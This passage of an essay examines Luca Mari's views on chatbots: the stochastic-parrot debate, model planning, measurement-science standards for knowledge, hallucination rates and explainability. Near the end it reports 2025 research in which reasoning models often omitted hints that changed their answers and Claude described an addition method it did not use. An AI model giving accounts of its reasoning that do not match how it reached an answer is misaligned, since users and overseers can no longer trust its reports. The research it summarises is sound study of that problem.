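A problem from an American school competition, shown on one of the slides, illustrates how such scoring can work. It asks for the sum of all number bases *b* greater than 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base *b*, "17" means *b* + 7 and "97" means 9*b* + 7, which equals 9(*b* + 7) − 56. So *b* + 7 must divide 56. It must also be greater than 16, which leaves 28 and 56. The bases are therefore 21 and 49, which add up to 70. A program can check for "70" without reading any of the steps, so it will reward any reasoning that produces that answer, including reasoning that no person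 has ever written down.

Mari quotes a passage by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who says that models could never have learned such problem-solving strategies by imitation, because people would not have known how to write them out. This passage is Mari's best evidence against the autocomplete claim. A reasoning model still produces one token at a time, but its developers no longer train it only to continue a text as a person would. The passage also gives some concrete meaning to his remark in Trento, reported by Bellasio, that chatbots now "choose logical paths".

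Karpathy's "never" is too strong, though. Mari's own slides list models that learned to reason by imitating only about 1,000 worked examples. Many of these examples came from other reasoning models, so trial and error may still have been needed to find the strategies. But a model that can learn them from so few examples had probably learned most of what it needed from ordinary text.

### Bender's clarifications and the Italian critics

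Bender has since clarified what she meant by "stochastic parrots". In May 2026 members of the Nexa mailing list discussed her clarifications under the heading *Pappagalli stocastici*, starting from a post by the journalist Alberto Puliafito. According to Puliafito, she says that the phrase is a metaphor, not an empirical hypothesis, and that people shouldn't use it to insult the technology. She also grants that models which link text to images can be argued to meet the 2020 definition of understanding, "albeit in an extremely thin way".

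This is a smaller retreat than Puliafito claims, because the 2020 argument was about systems that learn from linguistic form alone, and a picture of a bear is not linguistic form. But many of today's chatbots take in images, so a critic who accepts Bender and Koller's definition can no longer say flatly that they understand nothing. The disagreement is then about how limited their understanding is. If the parrot is only a metaphor, no experiment, including Mari's puzzle, can refute it. Experiments can only test the hypotheses that people attach to it, such as the claim that chatbots just repeat what they have read.

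Italian critics of AI disagree about the phrase. Daniela Tafani of the University of Pisa defended it on the same list in 2024, pointing out that it does not refer to the animal. In 2026 Massimo Ghisalberti called it false from the start, but he defended simple explanations of the mechanism because they show users that there is no magic in it.

Tesio, who maintains that ChatGPT knows nothing, also criticises Bender and Koller's definition of meaning. When we think in words, he says, we use language to organise our thoughts without intending to communicate anything. If so, meaning can't consist only of communicative intent, and a chatbot's lack of that intent would not by itself show that its words are meaningless.

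Mari comes closest to the claim about meaning when he discusses intention. In the 2026 article, he and his co-authors suggest that people reject a chatbot's account of why it gave an answer because they regard the chatbot as something without intentions, like thunder and lightning. They leave open whether and when people might come to explain a chatbot's behaviour by its aims, as we do with living beings, and call the question extremely delicate.

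Tesio's own theory is that an LLM is a compressed archive of texts. The compression loses detail, and a prompt close to some of the source texts makes the software reconstruct an approximation of them. He challenged Attardi to produce a reproducible result that the theory can't explain, one that the software could not have obtained by reorganising information already in its data.

The challenge is impossible to meet, because Tesio counts the program, its parameters, its initial state and all its inputs, even random ones, as data. The output of every computer program depends on these and nothing else. We can't learn whether LLMs are unintelligent from a theory that fits every possible output. Compression is also compatible with grasping a rule. There are a million sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 999, and by far the shortest way to store them all is to store the method of addition.

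### Planning and novelty

The open letter about LLMs that Attardi refused to sign also led to a dispute about how LLMs work. In the exchange, headed *Una visione realistica dell'Intelligenza Artificiale*, one side held that LLMs work "exactly" as next-token predictors, with extras that don't change their nature. The other replied that this describes only the surface. Both can be right, since a system may have to work out a good deal to predict one word well.

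In 2025, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described a clear case of a model planning ahead. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. Before the model wrote any of that line, its network already showed activity representing "rabbit", the word that later ended the line. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". So the model had picked a rhyme in advance and built the line towards it, although it was producing one token at a time.

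Attardi, in *Pappagalli stocastici*, cites later work by Anthropic on the inner workings of models. He also quotes Walter Quattrociocchi, a prominent critic of the claims made for LLMs, as accepting that large models keep track of context and statistically "prepare" a future rhyme. Attardi concludes that the models show signs of abstract knowledge, separate from the process that produces the words. Tesio replied that the active areas merely encode sequences of tokens that compress better together. But sequences usually compress better together because they have something in common, and if that is being about rabbits, Tesio's description is similar to Attardi's.

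The evidence on novelty was weaker when Mari began writing. According to VareseNews, Giordani said at the 2024 book launch that he would like AI to show him unfamiliar patterns of thought, but that ChatGPT's answers had none and so did not surprise him.

In June 2023, Mari asked GPT-4 to invent a language for chatbots. It proposed "ClarityLang", with markers for desire, doubt and fact and the word order object, subject, verb. No one had written sentences in this language before, so GPT-4 was not repeating a text. But its first example, "[book read] I", breaks its own rule by putting the verb before the subject. GPT-4 could combine familiar ideas about invented languages but did not apply them consistently. Mari did not comment on the error.

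Mathematics gives much stronger evidence. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. That score was enough for a gold medal. Contestants have to write full proofs, and the organisers choose new problems every year.

The models therefore cannot simply have copied the proofs from their training text. They presumably combined known techniques, but human mathematicians do that too. The parrot claim is false if it means that models only repeat what they have read.

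This does not settle the claim about meaning. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, can confirm that each step is correct from its form alone, without understanding any of it. So writing a correct proof does not show that a model understands it. It would be odd to say that a system that solves such hard problems has no grasp of them at all, but Bender and Koller could still ask whether it connects the word "three" with three coconuts on a beach.

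## What does the science of measurement say about when a chatbot's answer counts as knowledge?

In measurement science, someone who gives a correct answer must also be able to show how they obtained it and how far others can rely on it. A chatbot's answer from memory rarely meets these conditions, but an answer taken from a source the user can open may. Mari has applied some of these standards to chatbots, mainly in a 2023 article with two co-authors.

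### From data to knowledge

Near the end of the January 2023 interview, Mari told Giovannelli that it still makes sense to go on patiently collecting data, interpreting them as information and generating knowledge from that. He did not define the three terms there, but *Measurement Across the Sciences* (second edition, 2023) defines them. Mari wrote the book with Wilson and Maul, and it covers measurement in both the physical and the human sciences.

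The book defines data as differences, meaning that a signal is one thing but could have been another. Smoke on a hill is data because there might have been no smoke. Data become information when they refer to something, as smoke refers to fire once we assume that fires cause smoke. The book uses Plato's definition of knowledge as justified true belief.

A chatbot's tokens are data in this sense, since the software picks each one from a vocabulary of possible tokens. The book gives the standard formula for how much data such a choice conveys, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the item chosen. Developers use the same quantity as the penalty when they train LLMs. Mari and his co-authors regret that people call it "information", because it does not depend on what the signs refer to. They were not writing about LLMs, but it follows that the first stage of training rewards a model for predicting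 the signs, and only indirectly for being right about the world.

A chatbot's sentence about boiling water is information to a reader because it refers to water and is either true or false. Whether it gives the reader knowledge depends on what justifies it. The chatbot would also need beliefs to know anything itself, and measurement science has no theory of belief.

### Four ways of finding something online

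Mari described to Giovannelli how people decide whether to trust what they find on the web. A website supplies the context, much as the name of a newspaper or an author does in print. The context is less explicit in a search engine, so readers have to learn to look for clues such as the page's address. With a secondary or tertiary source, especially one open to anonymous contributors like Wikipedia, readers can find it hard to establish whether a claim is valid. ChatGPT is a fourth case, in which the data come from a context that is completely inaccessible.

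Wikipedia is better than Mari's ordering suggests, since its footnotes and public edit history often let a determined reader trace a claim further back than a newspaper would. The fourth is new because there is no source to look up. Training an LLM spreads what it takes from a vast number of texts across the same parameters and keeps no record of which text contributed to which answer.

Many chatbots now search the web and link to the pages they use, which brings their answers closer to the search-engine scenario, provided that the page supports the answer. Mari had tried something similar by October 2023, as he records in *About the contents of a scientific book* (Mari, 2023). He asked ChatGPT about his measurement book and, when it replied that it had no specific information, gave it the PDF. ChatGPT then wrote that chapter 7 discusses the quality of measurement in terms of "validity and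 reliability", which are the usual terms in psychological testing, but the chapter's own terms are objectivity and intersubjectivity. Mari answered "Nice job" and did not mention the error, though anyone can find it by checking the book.

Mari told Giovannelli that everyone should learn to recognise "socially reliable" information, but again he didn't define the term. In *Cos'è la metrologia, insomma?* (2017), Mari and Petri had used a similar phrase, *affidabilità sociale*, which they gave in English as "public trust". They said that measurement results have it because measurement has social prestige.

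Prestige can't be the full explanation, since people also trust prestigious sources that are wrong. A talk Mari gave less than three weeks after the interview suggests what else he had in mind. In the slides, *La nostra società ha bisogno di un po' di cultura metrologica?* (Mari, 2023), he quotes a complaint from the start of the French Revolution that abolishing feudalism was no use if the lords could still change their measures at will. A tenant who owes a bushel of grain needs a bushel that the landlord can't enlarge. Socially reliable information is presumably information that people with opposed interests can all check, not just information that many people believe.

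### What makes a measurement trustworthy

Mari, Wilson and Maul say a good measurement has objectivity and intersubjectivity. Objectivity is the extent to which the result is about the intended property and nothing else. Intersubjectivity is the extent to which different people, at different places and times, can interpret the result in the same way. Intersubjectivity comes from shared units and traceability, the documented chain of calibrations that links an instrument to a reference standard.

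A result can have one feature without the other. An uncalibrated thermometer responds to temperature, but its marks mean nothing to anyone else. Someone can also report a badly flawed measurement in standard units. Both features come in degrees, and the user can judge from the stated uncertainty how far the result falls short.

The book adds that a measurement must produce "explicitly justifiable information". Someone must be able, in principle, to explain how the result came about clearly enough for those affected to criticise it. A process that nobody can justify is not a measurement, even if its results are accurate.

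Mari, Carbone and colleagues (2017), in *A structural interpretation of measurement and some related epistemological issues*, a paper that Giordani co-wrote, had argued that measurement results deserve more trust than guesses because of the structure of the whole process. One of their examples is weighing a pair of stars that orbit each other. If *r* is the distance between the stars, *T* the time they take to complete an orbit and *G* the gravitational constant, their total mass is

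*M* = 4π²*r*³ / *GT*²

If distances are measured in multiples of the distance from the Earth to the Sun, times in years and masses in multiples of the Sun's mass, this becomes *M* = *r*³/*T*². In an invented example, two stars 20 units apart that take 80 years to complete an orbit have a total mass of 8,000/6,400, or 1.25 Suns. If one star is 8 units from their common centre of mass and the other is 12, the nearer one has 12/20 of the total, or 0.75 Suns. An error of 5% in *r* produces an error of about 15% in the mass, so astronomers can work out how far to trust the result.

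Astronomers know the masses of stars without weighing them directly, so a chatbot's lack of direct access to the world does not by itself rule out knowledge. But astronomers can check each step from the telescope observations to the calculated mass, while users can't check the steps by which a chatbot produces an answer from its parameters.

Some philosophers, known as reliabilists, would reject the demand for explicit justification. They hold that a true belief is knowledge if a reliable process produced it. Most people can recognise a friend's face without being able to explain how, and reliabilists would say they know who it is. On that view, a chatbot that is almost always right about a certain kind of question could give its users knowledge without explaining anything.

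Mari and his co-authors do not expect everyone who uses a thermometer to study how it works. They say an honestly stated uncertainty is an effective substitute for that study. But someone must have examined the process well enough to state that uncertainty.

### The same figure from a thermometer and a chatbot

Suppose a museum curator has to keep a storeroom below 22 °C. The alcohol in her thermometer has stopped 84 mm up the tube. Mari and Petri (2023), in *Measurement*, count this position as data. Only calibration turns it into a temperature. To calibrate this thermometer, someone compared it with a reference instrument, whose own calibration traces back to a standard, and found that 84 mm corresponds to 21.3 °C.

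Her uncertainty has several sources. Say that the calibration contributes 0.05 °C, reading the mark 0.03 °C and differences between parts of the room 0.08 °C. If the sources are independent, their squares add up:

√(0.05² + 0.03² + 0.08²) ≈ 0.10 °C

Metrologists usually double this figure to get a range that covers the true temperature about 95% of the time, so the result is 21.3 ± 0.2 °C. Since even 21.5 °C is below the limit, she can leave the cooling alone. If the limit were 21.4 °C, she could not tell from the same reading whether the temperature was below it.

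Now suppose she asks a chatbot with no connection to the room, and it answers "21.3 °C". The figure means the same to everyone, but it reflects what people have written about storerooms in general, not the temperature of hers. Even if it is right, she has a true belief by luck, which is not knowledge. Adding "± 0.2 °C" would not help, because the chatbot can produce a plausible range in the same way as a plausible temperature.

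If an engineer connects the chatbot to the thermometer, the curator can know the temperature from the chatbot's answer, as she could from a colleague who reads the display aloud. The connection changes where the figure comes from, but the chatbot itself may be exactly the same.

The boiling point of water is an intermediate case. The chatbot has measured nothing, but many of its training texts ultimately depend on measurements, and a user can quickly confirm the answer in a textbook. A user who has good evidence that chatbots are right about elementary physics can reasonably be said to know the boiling point from a chatbot's answer. For an obscure date or a rare disease, the user would need evidence that chatbots are right about that kind of question.

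### Mari's own comparison

In *Una breve introduzione ai sistemi di intelligenza artificiale nella prospettiva della metrologia*, Mari, Bertolotti and Petri (2023) draw two direct links between chatbots and measurement. The first is that chatbots are not always "trustable", because they sometimes make false statements and can't recognise them as false. The second is that chatbots are not "explainable", because their structure is too complex for anyone to reconstruct the reasons for their behaviour easily. Mari and his co-authors treat the first as a problem of objectivity and the second as one of intersubjectivity, and consider both open. They add that chatbots are not "accountable", since society does not seem ready to hold non-human entities responsible for what they produce.

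The link with objectivity is a good one. A poor thermometer responds to air pressure as well as temperature, and a chatbot's answer may similarly depend on the wording of the question, or on how often a phrase occurs in its training texts, as well as on the facts.

Explainability has a weaker link with intersubjectivity. "The Rhine is about 1,230 km long" means the same to everyone, whether or not anyone can explain how a chatbot arrived at it. The article connects explanation to intersubjectivity by describing intersubjective information as information that everyone can interpret, "and therefore justify", in the same way. But people can understand a claim without being able to justify it. *Measurement Across the Sciences* treats justification as a further condition, and explainability belongs under that condition.

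In October 2023 Mari made a forecast about all three problems in his slides for a conference in Milan, *Some introductory ideas for the panel "AI: across innovations and ethics"* (Mari, 2023). He expected chatbots to become significantly more trustable but only marginally more explainable, and accountability to "remain out of scope".

### Mistakes and guesses

In his August 2023 conversation with ChatGPT, Mari suggested that mistakes are the price of creativity. ChatGPT agreed, though his question invited it to.

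A chatbot picks tokens partly at random, which varies its answers and sometimes produces a wrong word. But if the most likely continuation is false, a chatbot with no randomness will give the same false answer every time. Metrologists distinguish precision, the agreement of repeated results with each other, from trueness, the closeness of their average to a reference value. Removing the randomness improves only precision. For the same reason, asking a chatbot a question ten times can show that its answer is unstable, but can't reveal a mistake it repeats every time.

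ChatGPT similarly distinguished mistakes, which are often random, from biases, which are consistent. Mari replied that, "as someone says", data that faithfully reflect an unequal society are unbiased as such. This is right in a metrologist's sense, since a thermometer is not biased for showing that a cold room is cold. But training texts record what people chose to write, so they may not reflect society faithfully.

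Measuring how good chatbots are is difficult. Mari and Bertolotti (2024), in *Un'analisi preliminare della metrologia dell'intelligenza artificiale*, compare it to marking an oral exam, because each question may depend on the previous answers. They point out that the usual benchmarks avoid this problem by asking single questions, but this increases the risk that developers train their models to pass the test.

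AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the firm Artificial Analysis, addresses the narrower question of whether a model guesses when it lacks the answer. The firm calculates the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. A model that always declined in these cases would score 0%, and one that never declined would score 100%. The published rates vary widely between models.

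The firm calls this the "hallucination rate", but it is not the probability that a given answer is false. Imagine two models that each face 1,000 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Guessing rate | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 900 | 59 | 41 | 59% | 6.2% |
| Model B | 400 | 24 | 576 | 4% | 5.7% |

The two models have very different guessing rates, but their answers are about equally likely to be wrong. A user who wants something like a measurement uncertainty needs the last column, preferably calculated from questions similar to their own. The guessing rate is still useful because it shows how well a model detects questions it can't answer. The large differences between models also suggest that a model can converse well without guessing often.

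### Can a chatbot explain its answer?

In January 2023, Mari thought the reasons for ChatGPT's answers were hardly worth investigating, and in October that year he still called chatbots "usually not explainable". Bellasio, not Mari, claimed in 2025 that chatbots can explain their answers. Mari said in Trento that they now "choose logical paths". This is compatible with his forecast that they would become only slightly more explainable, since a system can follow a path without reporting it accurately.

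Research from 2025 gives good reason for caution. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

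Lindsey and his colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. One path in the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. The experiment shows that a model can give a sensible explanation that doesn't match how it reached its answer, though newer models may be better or worse at reporting their reasoning.

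How much this matters depends on the question. The school method of addition proves that 36 + 59 = 95, whatever happened inside the network, and mathematicians accept a proof without asking how its author thought of it. But if a chatbot gives the temperature of a storeroom and says that it read the thermometer when it did not, its explanation justifies nothing, however reasonable it sounds. Bellasio's claim is therefore most useful where readers can check the steps themselves instead of having to take the chatbot's word for what it did.

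In those cases someone else has to vouch for the answer. Mari, Wilson and Maul describe a result with an honestly stated uncertainty as a "pledge" by the measurer that the result is justified. In his October 2025 slides, Mari writes that it will increasingly matter who is responsible for things, and less whether people or artificial entities make them. An engineer who has tested the museum's chatbot against the thermometer can make that pledge to the curator and take responsibility if the collection is damaged.
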